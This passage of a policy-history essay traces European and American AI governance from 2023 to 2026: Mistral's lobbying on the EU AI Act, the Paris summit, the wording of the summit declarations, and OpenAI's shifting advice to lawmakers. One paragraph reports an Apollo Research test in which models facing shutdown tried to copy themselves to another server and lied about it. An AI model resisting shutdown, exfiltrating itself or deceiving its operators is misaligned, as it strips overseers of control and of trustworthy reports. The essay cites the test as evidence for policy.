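By the summer of 2023 O was working for Mistral AI, a French developer that three engineers had started that spring. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) lists him among the company's early advisers and major shareholders. In June the European Parliament voted for stricter duties on the makers of general-purpose models. O helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies claimed that the Act would endanger Europe's "competitiveness and technological sovereignty". Mistral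 also opened a lobbying office in Brussels and put O in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

Mistral had only 22 employees but unusual access to government. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's technology department just over two months after the company began, and that President Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce something based on it the next. Cédric O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI, along with representatives of Google and Meta.

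In mid-November, Italy, France and Germany set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the danger lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology itself. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models, the large models on which companies build general-purpose products, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Each developer would have to publish a model card describing what a model can do, its limits and the results of tests for bias and security. The contents would follow industry best practice. "No sanctions would be applied initially." If developers repeatedly broke the rules and did not correct the problem, governments could consider penalties after a period of observation and a study of what had gone wrong.

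The Bletchley Declaration left each country free to choose its own rules, so France's position did not breach it. But its signatories had also agreed that the developers of the most powerful models were especially responsible for safety, and the three governments now opposed a "two-tier approach" that would have put heavier duties on those developers. They said they wanted to let European companies emerge in the "global race of AI".

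The final deal in December gave them much of what they wanted. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, negotiators deleted most of the binding duties that Parliament had proposed for general-purpose models, such as checks on fundamental rights, and left mainly transparency rules. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable for us". The three governments did not get everything they wanted, because the Act still has two tiers, with stricter duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

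### How much Mistral explains

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) described a "U-turn" by Germany, France and Italy under pressure from their domestic AI companies. According to PYMNTS, Catherine Morin-Desailly said in the French Senate that O and Mistral had influenced the government's position. France's ethics authority had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues after he left office. The public record of his activity does not by itself show that he broke this rule, because he could also make his views known through an open letter, a Brussels office and a seat on an official committee.

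This is stronger evidence of a company's influence than anything in the British case. A named person held opposite views before and after he joined the company, there is a record of private access, and the government's position then moved in the company's favour. Polu also described how the influence worked, although he had an interest in seeming important.

The German evidence is similar but easier to overrate. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, met ministers and senior officials 12 times between June and November 2023. In lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl, the company argued that the law should cover applications of AI and not models. The same argument appears in the three-country paper. But the Commission had also built its original 2021 proposal around applications, so German officials could have found the idea without Aleph Alpha.

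French officials also had older reasons to agree with Mistral. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, notes that Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018 and had long wanted a European "third way" between the United States and China. This was only a general wish before 2023, but with Mistral, France had a company to protect, and O could tell ministers exactly which rules might hurt it.

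The argument about sovereignty looked weaker two months after the deal, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was to invest €15 million and distribute Mistral's models on its servers. The two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied on the Act, as MLex reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Some members of the European Parliament asked whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front. The overlap alone does not show that it had, since Mistral, as a small company, could have wanted both looser rules and a rich partner for its own reasons.

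### Why France chose the word "action"

A French government commission on AI published its strategy in March 2024. Pouget writes that the commission largely dismissed the risks of frontier models as hype and suggested that talk of these risks was helping to justify barriers that would keep the dominant companies, most of them American, in control of the market. President Biden's executive order included a plan to track foreign customers of American cloud companies, which the commission's members saw as a way to slow foreign AI and make economic espionage easier.

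Anne Bouverot, a former telecommunications executive with a doctorate in AI, co-chaired the commission. She was finishing its report when one of Macron's aides telephoned to ask her to organise the summit. The report treated the main subject of the Bletchley summit as a distraction, and Bouverot was now in charge of the Paris agenda.

Macron received AI researchers and entrepreneurs at the Élysée on 21 May 2024, when leaders at Seoul were already using the summit's new name. He called AI a strategic priority and said France was devoting almost €2.5 billion to it from its national investment plan, according to the French government's *L’IA comme un accelerateur et un differentiateur d’innovation* (2024). In July, Pouget wrote that France had "deprioritized" the dangers that Britain and the United States had put first.

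Bouverot later gave two reasons for the name in a podcast interview quoted in *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025). She thought that "safety" tended to make people concentrate on risks and so stopped them from "being on the front foot". With this, the official in charge explicitly rejected the safety framing. She also wanted to show, after two summits, that governments were "not just meeting to meet". That reason would have suited a safety summit equally well, and France could have kept both "safety" and "action" in the name.

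Bouverot also rejected one of its main claims, that people might lose control of an AI system. The Paris programme did not mention this possibility, and she said there was "no evidence of that risk today". This was too strong. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research had placed leading models in a scenario where their operators planned to shut them down, and some tried to copy themselves to another server and then lied about it. The scenario was artificial and the attempts failed, so the experiment did not show that a model could escape. But it was evidence about what models might try, and Yoshua Bengio was citing such results as a reason for governments to take precautions.

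France sometimes acknowledged the danger. In May 2024 it issued a joint declaration with China that addressed safety and existential risk, according to Neuillé. About a week before the summit it announced INESIA, its equivalent of an AI safety institute. French officials seem to have been willing to study extreme risks as long as these did not become the focus of the summit or of European law.

### Von der Leyen in 2023 and 2025

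Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the extinction-risk statement in full in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, six weeks before Sunak did the same in London. She attributed it to hundreds of developers, academics and experts, and warned that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected. She called for a global framework of "guardrails, governance and guiding innovation", and proposed an international panel of scientists on AI like the one on climate change. She also offered European start-ups the use of public supercomputers to train their models.

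In the same address, von der Leyen announced that she had asked Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, to write a report on Europe's competitiveness. She was therefore already worried about Europe falling behind when she warned of extinction. In *The Future of European Competitiveness*, published in September 2024, Draghi estimated that the EU needed to invest an extra €750 to €800 billion a year. He wrote that about 70 percent of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States, and he criticised the burden of European technology rules, including parts of the AI Act. A year after von der Leyen had used the extinction statement to talk about AI as a threat to human existence, Draghi described Europe's weak productivity as "an existential challenge", and he included having too little AI among the economic failures behind it.

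On 11 February 2025 von der Leyen told the Paris summit that the AI race was "far from being over" and that global leadership was still "up for grabs". She announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion. The plan included €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. She did not mention extinction. She still defended the AI Act, but now argued that it replaced 27 sets of national rules with one and that safety was good for business. She also promised to cut red tape.

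On the same day, the Commission adopted its 2025 work programme, which included the AI Liability Directive among the proposals it would withdraw. The directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts order a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it foresaw no agreement among governments and Parliament. Victims kept some protection because the EU had extended its general law on defective products to software a few months earlier.

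The Commission must have prepared the programme before the American vice-president spoke in Paris that day, although the timing made it look like a concession to him. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the Financial Times that Europe wanted to cut red tape to become more competitive, not because of American pressure. An official in her post would probably have said so either way. Draghi's report is better evidence, because it made the same argument two months before the American election.

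Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission throughout this period, but the politics around her changed. The June 2024 elections moved the European Parliament to the right, and she needed its support for a second term. The Commission softened its language on AI regulation more than it softened the law. The AI Act's duties for the most powerful models took effect in August 2025 as planned, so the EU had binding rules on frontier developers that neither Britain nor the American federal government had.

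### The summit's agenda and its money

The summit's main sessions took place in the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall in central Paris. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* presents them as part of a week of events and promises AI that "preserve[s] our sovereignty". The organisers chose five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust in AI. Many sessions ran at the same time, so people who attended one on safety had to miss others. A separate business day took place at Station F, a large start-up centre elsewhere in Paris.

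Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI in a television appearance the evening before the summit opened. According to Piquard, in *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés*, he called it France's equivalent of Stargate, the American data-centre project that Trump had presented in January. Stargate's backers had spoken of $500 billion, a similar sum per person, since the United States has about five times as many people as France. Both figures were what investors planned to spend over the following years.

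The comparison shows which contest Macron wanted the French public to think about. He made it again at the close of the summit's first day, when he answered Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug", a reference to France's supply of nuclear electricity. He still supported regulation. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said at the summit, according to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*. Like von der Leyen, he justified rules as a way to help AI spread.

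The public-interest part of the agenda was much smaller. Several governments and foundations launched a body to fund shared resources, such as datasets for languages that commercial developers neglect. It began with $400 million, less than 0.5% of the French investment figure.

### What became of the safety report and the thresholds

Governments at Bletchley had asked for a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Bengio's team published the full version, the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025 with the backing of 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. It gave participants in the Paris summit a common account of the evidence less than two weeks before they met, but they made little use of it, and the governments did not mention it in their final statement. In its *AI Action Summit report*, the UN-linked programme AI for Good found the safety report "somewhat out of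 kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules", and recorded a former Chinese ambassador's suggestion that it was too long to read.

Ministers at Seoul had also hoped to propose thresholds for severe risk in time for the French summit. The statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada contains no thresholds and no new date for agreeing on them. Its signatories "note" the voluntary commitments from earlier summits and commend those meetings for their work on safety.

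Bouverot had said beforehand that companies had already made "quite a lot of commitments" and that France would try to make them compatible with one another. This was reasonable, because another promise adds little when a developer has already made several that overlap. But setting the missing thresholds was the governments' responsibility, and without an official standard, each developer still decided for itself what counted as too dangerous. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI warned before the summit that commitments "without follow-ups might just be empty words".

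### Vance's speech

JD Vance spoke on the second day, for about fifteen and a half minutes. It was the Trump administration's first public speech devoted to AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*. He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that the administration would avoid excessive regulation, that American systems would be free of ideological bias, and that AI would create jobs and not replace workers.

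JD Vance's best-known line at the summit was that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building, from power plants to chip factories. This makes safety and building sound like alternatives, but a country can build power plants and test models at the same time, as Biden's officials had tried to do.

Vance made a more substantial argument about who benefits from safety rules. He said that those demanding the strictest regulation were very often the market leaders, and that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules would help the public or the incumbent. The French AI commission had made nearly the same argument a year earlier. But the French feared that such rules would protect American companies from European competitors, while Vance wanted to keep American companies ahead and thought new American firms would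 do this better without the rules. Suspicion of the leading developers could therefore support both French and American policy.

Vance's argument is a good reason to examine a company's proposal but a poor reason to reject it, because a rule can help a large company and still prevent harm. He also did not consider that a large company may benefit from having no rules, or that many people asking for rules, such as Bengio, had no product to protect.

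Vance was most hostile to Europe when he talked about the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal and harmful content online, and the EU's privacy law, which he said burdened small companies with endless costs. He did not mention the AI Act, and he asked Europeans to look at AI with optimism. His threat that America "cannot and will not accept" tighter rules on its technology companies covered all of them, including social media companies.

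Vance did describe dangers from AI. He accused authoritarian governments of stealing it and using it for spying, censorship and propaganda, and promised to stop adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Near the end of his speech, he told a story about holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He compared AI to such weapons, which he said were dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones. In this comparison, the danger depends on who has the technology. That leaves out systems that their own makers fail to control, which had been one of the two kinds of danger in the Bletchley Declaration.

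Vance added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". Accounts of the speech as a complete rejection of safety omit this sentence, which is consistent with the administration's later decision to keep a small programme of voluntary testing. Safety officials could have read it as permission to continue their work, but Vance did not say which concerns remained or what anyone should do about them. He went straight back to the opportunity that America must not "squander".

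### Who signed and who refused

The final statement called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China, India, Japan, Canada and all 27 EU members signed it, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The Canadian list includes 58 states, though news reports gave slightly different totals. EU member governments had unanimously approved the text on 6 February, before the summit, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025).

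The United States gave no detailed public reason for refusing to sign, but Vance's speech and the wording of the text suggest the most likely ones. The signatories praised UN agreements on AI, gave priority to the environment, and called for global discussion of gender equality and linguistic diversity. Trump had begun withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement on his first day in office, and had ordered officials to keep "engineered social agendas" out of AI. His government could hardly have endorsed this wording three weeks later. The few lines on safety were probably not the obstacle, since they contained no new commitments.

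A British spokesperson cited national security and "global governance", and a minister, Alex Norris, denied that Britain was siding with the United States, according to eWeek. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity about governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions AI raised for security. If this explanation is accurate, Britain refused to sign partly because the text contained too little about danger, while the Americans objected to international rules and social aims.

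The British criticism of the text was fair. The word "risk" appears in it once, about AI's effects on "information integrity", and there is no mention of weapons or cyberattacks. Three days after refusing to sign, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute to emphasise security, which is consistent with the spokesperson's account. But a year later Britain and the United States both endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that contained even less about danger. This makes it harder to believe that the limited language on security was Britain's main reason for refusing in Paris. A wish to avoid publicly disagreeing with a new American administration would explain both decisions, though no document shows that ministers were thinking this way.

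### The declarations compared

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It lasted five days and was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists endorsements from 87 countries, including China and Russia, as well as from the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

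Between the Paris and New Delhi summits, the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity at their annual meeting in Canada (G7, 2025). Both the American and British governments took part in the statement, although it is not one of the AI summit declarations.

The table gives the length of each text and how often four words appear per 1,000 words. The counts include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based" and exclude lists of signatories. The G7 figures are for the main statement without its annex.

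| Text | Words | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Innovation" | "Opportunity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 1,135 | 15.9 | 10.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 682 | 5.9 | 11.7 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 796 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| G7 statement, June 2025 | 1,022 | 1.0 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 916 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

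Governments used the word "risk" 18 times at Bletchley, four times at Seoul and once in Paris. The New Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety". Both words were already missing from the draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated eight days before the summit's final meetings began, so negotiators did not remove them at the last minute.

The word "opportunity" appeared at a higher rate at Bletchley than in Paris or New Delhi. Governments had always talked about the benefits of AI, and the main change was that they stopped mentioning its dangers alongside them. "Innovation" became more common, but most of that increase had happened by the Seoul summit.

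These rates are easily skewed. The texts are short, so one more use of a word in the Seoul Declaration would raise its rate by 1.5. Names also inflate the counts. One of the four uses of "safety" in the Paris statement is in the title of the Bletchley summit. Including the annex to the G7 statement, a plan to help small businesses adopt AI, would raise that document's rate for "opportunity" to 3.3.

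A word count also ignores how people use the word. The only "risks" in the G7 statement are those of "disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution", which is the competitiveness framing applied to poorer countries. Vance said "safety" five times in Paris, more often than the word appears in the statement he refused to endorse, but twice he was warning politicians to be suspicious of safety rules. Counts can also understate concern when people use synonyms. The New Delhi declaration has a section called "Secure and Trusted AI", so its signatories still had some worries about how systems behave, but they named no particular danger there and recommended "industry-led voluntary measures".

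The New Delhi text uses weaker verbs than the Bletchley one. In the Bletchley text, as published by the UK Government, countries "resolve" to do four things, including building shared evidence about the risks of frontier AI. In New Delhi they mostly "take note" of projects, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. Neither text was binding, but the earlier one at least gave governments something to report back on. The weaker verbs may be a result of the longer list of signatories, since all 87 countries had to accept the wording. The New Delhi text also does not mention gender equality or human rights, which probably made it easier for the United States to accept.

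### A wider agenda or a missed chance

People who welcomed the Paris agenda had two good arguments. The first was the familiar one that Bletchley had neglected present harms. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who attended Bletchley, called its emphasis on existential risk "really problematic", and Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face said that much of the talk about existential risk gave policymakers nothing specific to do. The second argument was about fairness between countries. As Pouget observed, many governments' biggest worry about AI was missing its benefits, and France was better placed than the United States to speak for them.

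In Paris, governments agreed to set up a network of observatories to study how AI changes jobs, and welcomed an observatory, with the International Energy Agency, on how much energy AI uses. It was the first of these summits at which governments discussed energy. Little had come out of the Bletchley summit on either jobs or energy, though both issues affect far more people today than AI systems escaping human control.

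Critics mostly complained that France had reduced the summit's focus on safety to make room for other subjects. Stuart Russell said before the summit that people concerned with safety felt the subject had been "downgraded". Andrea Miotti of Control AI, which campaigns against extreme risks, thought France was turning the event into an "industry fair". Afterwards, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a missed opportunity. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, judged that governments had turned a crucial chance for international cooperation into a "showcase of national technological ambitions".

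The two judgements conflict less than they seem to. Governments can discuss jobs and energy at a summit and still agree on thresholds for dangerous models, and Bengio said he fully supported the French aim of spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries. Anderljung suggested linking that aim to safety, so that countries receiving help with AI would commit to good safety practice. The wider agenda cannot excuse the loss of the thresholds, because they would have needed only one of many working groups.

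Pouget had warned in July 2024 that France would have to persuade other countries that it was not simply protecting its own AI companies, and that it needed to give its own account of the risks rather than deny the ones others described. France made some progress on the risks by putting jobs and the environment on the agenda. It was less convincing about its motives, because it had weakened European rules on Mistral's behalf in late 2023 and then opened its summit by announcing €109 billion of investment, including a data centre for Mistral.

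## What AI companies told governments, 2023 to 2025

Mistral argued for light rules from its first months. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked American senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful models, but two years later he told another group of senators that a government approval system would be "disastrous". Microsoft changed its position in much the same way, while Meta's hardly changed. Anthropic kept warning about extreme risks while calling for democracies to stay ahead of China.

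These companies made separate claims about how soon very powerful AI would arrive and what governments should do about it. A forecast of powerful AI within a few years can support either strict oversight or building data centres faster, so a company can reverse its advice without changing its forecast.

### Altman's request for a licensing agency

In testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Altman called regulation of AI "essential" (Altman 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). He recommended "licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Companies would have to test such models before release, bring in outside testers and publish the results.

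John Kennedy, a Republican senator, asked the witnesses for specific rules, and Altman named three, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023). A new agency would license any project above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. It would set tests that a model had to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape. Independent experts would check the results. Lindsey Graham, another Republican, liked the idea that an agency could put a careless company out of business.

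IBM's representative at the same hearing, Christina Montgomery, disagreed with Altman. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than "regulating the technology itself", and thought existing regulators could start work immediately. France, Germany and Italy took a similar position six months later.

Altman told the senators that current models did not need a licensing agency, but that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would, and that reaching it "may take a long time, I'm not sure". Six days later he and two co-founders were more specific about timing. They wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that within ten years AI could conceivably outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. Citing possible existential risk, they proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which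 inspects nuclear sites. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast their models improved each year.

OpenAI wanted to exempt weaker models from licences and audits, which it described as "burdensome" for them. Altman also told the senators that American leadership in AI was "critical". Dislike of broad regulation and concern with national advantage were therefore present in 2023, although they were secondary to the warnings.

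### From licences to power plants

By July 2024 Altman had put national advantage first. His Washington Post article *Who will control the future of AI?* described a choice between AI led by America and its allies and AI led by authoritarian governments, with "no third option". He wanted better protection against the theft of models, many more data centres and power plants, and a clear policy on exports and foreign investment. His fourth request was for new international norms, "with a particular focus on safety", which he said would require continuing to talk to China.

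He did not mention licences. He now called the atomic energy agency "just one potential model" for international cooperation. Another was ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. ICANN has no inspectors, so it would be a poor model for anyone worried about a company losing control of its AI.

GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described a "general undertone" that government should trust the industry to regulate itself. That is fair on safety rules, but Altman was asking government to do a great deal in other areas. In an interview, he complained that Washington was not showing "the level of seriousness that this warrants", according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024).

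In September 2024 Altman published an essay called "The Intelligence Age", in which he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, pointed out how vague this was, since 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days is almost 14. Altman predicted "massive prosperity" and expected people to eventually fix the climate and settle in space. He mentioned risks, including disruption to jobs, but the danger he described most vividly was a shortage of AI. Without enough infrastructure, he wrote in a passage quoted in Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), AI would be a scarce resource "that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. To prevent this, he called for more chips and more energy.

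OpenAI turned these ideas into a policy programme, the Economic Blueprint, published on 13 January 2025 in the last week of Biden's presidency (GZERO Media, 2025). The company asked for national investment in data centres, chip factories and power plants, and for permission to export frontier models to allies. It wanted any rules to apply nationwide so that developers would not face a different law in each state. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared AI to electricity and said there was "a window to get all this right" (Axios, *OpenAI's new "blueprint"*, 2025). OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025) announced that Altman would hold an event in Washington ten days after Trump's inauguration to show how AI could drive economic growth.

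In March 2025, the White House was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) began OpenAI's submission by quoting Trump's order on sustaining America's "global dominance". In a summary, OpenAI promised to defend people's freedom to use AI against both "autocratic powers" and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". Two years after calling regulation essential, the company proposed that developers cooperate with the federal government voluntarily and get relief from state AI laws in return.

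### "Disastrous"

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, asked him how harmful it would be for America to follow the EU and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." He was objecting to government approval and said nothing against companies testing their own models. Lima-Strong (2025) describes the answer more broadly when introducing the transcript in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, reporting that Altman called it "disastrous" to make developers vet their systems before release.

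Cruz's question was loaded, and few witnesses would have defended anything he called heavy-handed. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and in 2023 Altman had wanted an agency that could grant and withdraw licences. He now argued that if rules restricted American companies' access to computing power, algorithms or data, people would switch to a better product from somewhere else. He could have told Cruz that a lighter form of approval would be useful for the most powerful models, but he did not.

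Altman accepted some regulation. When Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said, "No, I think some policy is good." He added that he had become "more afraid that it could go too far" as he learned more about how the world works. He also agreed with another Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, that rules should depend on the level of risk. When Maria Cantwell asked whether America needed its standards agency, NIST, to set standards for AI, the witnesses from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

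Altman (2025) made a much firmer forecast in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, writing that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI "during President Trump's time in office", which ends in January 2029. He acknowledged that AGI would create new risks and had to be safe, but the only safeguards he described were OpenAI's own.

Altman also argued, as he had earlier in *Three Observations*, that expecting AGI soon is a reason to build more infrastructure. He claimed that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If one step of improvement takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times and three take a thousand. He believed continuing was still worthwhile because the value of each step to society grows even faster than its cost, and the price of a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. On this view AGI arrives soon only if someone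 pays for an enormous increase in computing power, so his forecast was also a request for infrastructure.

### Shorter forecasts and looser rules

The table separates OpenAI's forecasts from its main requests.

| Date | Text | How soon | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman's first testimony | AGI "may take a long time" | Licences, compulsory tests and audits |
| May 2023 | OpenAI on superintelligence | Better than experts in most fields, conceivably within ten years | International inspections |
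| July 2024 | Altman's newspaper article | A "decisive period" after advances that will come soon | Infrastructure, security and an American-led coalition |
| September 2024 | "The Intelligence Age" | Superintelligence possibly in "a few thousand days" | Cheap and abundant computing power |
| January 2025 | Economic Blueprint | A "window" for decisions now (Lehane) | Investment, exports and national rules |
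| March 2025 | Submission to the White House | "At the doorstep" of the Intelligence Age | Fewer laws and less bureaucracy |
| May 2025 | Altman's second testimony | AGI by January 2029 | Infrastructure, and rules that do "not slow us down" |

OpenAI came to expect powerful AI sooner and with more confidence, although part of this change reflects a change in definition. In 2023 the company was thinking of systems better than experts in most fields. By 2025 Altman was defining AGI as a system that works "at human level, in many fields", which is easier to achieve.

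The advice moved in the opposite direction from what Altman's first testimony implied. He had justified a licensing agency by the approach of AGI, so the case for the agency should have become stronger as AGI came closer. He never explained to the senators in 2025 why it had not. He expected AGI to bring new risks, so he could not easily argue that it now looked less dangerous. He did say that OpenAI had once worried about the effects of ChatGPT's mistakes and had found that "users are smart", but experience with a chatbot is weak evidence about the systems he had wanted to license.

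Rivalry with China is a better defence of Altman's change of mind. He told Cruz that American models were ahead by "not a huge amount of time", and a slow approval process might give the lead to a country with fewer scruples. But senators had also raised China in 2023. When Graham said that regulation would never work without dealing with China, Altman replied that this was why the world needed controls with "global effect". He first treated the rivalry as a reason for international rules and later as a reason for speed. In Britain, Matt Clifford's argument from rapid progress had changed in much the same way.

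Altman also had different audiences. The first hearing was called "Rules for Artificial Intelligence", and one senator at it wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Cruz opened the second by saying that America had to beat China. OpenAI has kept adjusting its tone since. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* (2026) argues that the company wrote its 2026 plan for industrial policy to appeal to Democrats, the party likely to win that year's midterm elections. This is an opinion piece in a hostile magazine, but its claim is plausible because OpenAI quoted Trump at the top of another document.

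### Microsoft, Google, Meta and Anthropic

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor at the time, changed its position just as sharply. In May 2023, nine days after Altman's first testimony, it published *Governing AI*, which supported a new agency and licences for highly capable models. At the 2025 hearing, its president, Brad Smith, agreed with Altman's answer to Cruz and warned against "pre-approval requirements", including at the state level.

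Smith argued for speed without relying on a date for AGI. He told the senators that 18 percent of the world's people live in China, 4 percent in the United States and 78 percent elsewhere, and that the country whose technology the 78 percent adopted would win the race. He cited Huawei, the Chinese company that became hard to replace once countries had built their mobile networks with its equipment. Microsoft sells software and computing power worldwide, so his argument concerned its own market as well as America's.

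Google's change was gentler. In 2020 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that good regulation would consider "safety, explainability, fairness and accountability". In an article for the 2025 Paris summit he wrote that successful policy "addresses risks, without stymying innovation, progress and the positive impacts". In both statements, which Pérez-Urbina compares, Pichai accepted that governments should deal with risk, but in the second he also warned about the harm regulation can do. A month later, in its advice for the Action Plan, Google complained more bluntly that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks, and it welcomed signs that this was changing under Trump.

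Meta had never accepted the warnings about extreme risk, and its doubts were as strong before governments lost interest in the subject as they were afterwards. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that debate about existential risk was premature until someone could design a system that learned as well as a cat. Meta released the weights of its leading models for anyone to download, and rules requiring tight control over powerful models would have threatened that strategy. In July 2024, two days before Altman's article, Mark Zuckerberg argued that keeping American models closed would not stop China from getting them, because they were easy to steal. Altman responded to the same risk by asking for stronger defences against theft.

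Anthropic forecast timelines as short as OpenAI's. In his statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, AI would resemble a new country of highly intelligent people. He called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to address the misuse of AI for weapons, the danger of systems acting on their own, and economic disruption. He also wanted governments to make sure that companies were open about the safety plans they had promised at Seoul.

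The first item on Amodei's list, though, was that democracies should keep their lead and stop authoritarian countries from using AI to dominate the world militarily. Anthropic's advice for the Action Plan similarly gave officials arguments about both the dangers of AI and beating China. It asked the government to keep testing models for threats to national security, tighten controls on chip exports, and add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027.

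Anthropic expected AGI within a few years and feared China, but it still asked for government testing. OpenAI's similar forecast and its fear of China therefore did not by themselves force it to give up on licences.

### Scoring what executives wrote

Pérez-Urbina tried to measure such changes systematically by looking for what he calls the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", an excessive trust in technology to solve social problems. People who hold it tend to see social problems as technical ones, seek a single fix, consider technology better than other approaches, and have an almost religious faith in its future.

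He began with 19 people who run or finance leading AI companies, most of them American. He collected 32 articles, blog posts and book chapters of at least 750 words, all published since 2017. He then chose two texts by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject. Four of the seven now lead developers or their AI divisions: Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. The other three, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja, are investors.

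Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences according to a list of attitudes. Each label has a weight of one or two and counts either for or against the doctrine. He then adjusted the totals to a rate per 1,000 words and calculated two scores:

- **Adherence** is the total for the doctrine minus the total against it.
- **Balance** is the smaller total divided by the sum of both. It runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly divided one.

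In an invented article of 1,000 words, the author promises in four sentences that AI will create a far better world and in another proposes a technical fix for a danger. Each of these five sentences counts two points, which makes 10 points for the doctrine. The author also admits a risk in three sentences, at one point each, and suggests a new law in one, which counts two points because a law is not a technical solution. That makes 5 points against the doctrine. Adherence is 10 − 5 = 5, and balance is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. If the author deletes the sentence about the law, adherence rises to 7 and balance falls to 3 ÷ 13, or about 0.23.

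Adherence rose for five of the seven authors, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Suleyman moved in the opposite direction after ChatGPT appeared. The most extreme scores in both directions come from late 2023 onwards, so the group's views were also diverging. Pérez-Urbina found that 13 of the 14 authors' texts contained an admission of risk followed by a sentence that justified the risk, played it down or offered a technical solution. The exception, a manifesto by Andreessen, contains no such admission.

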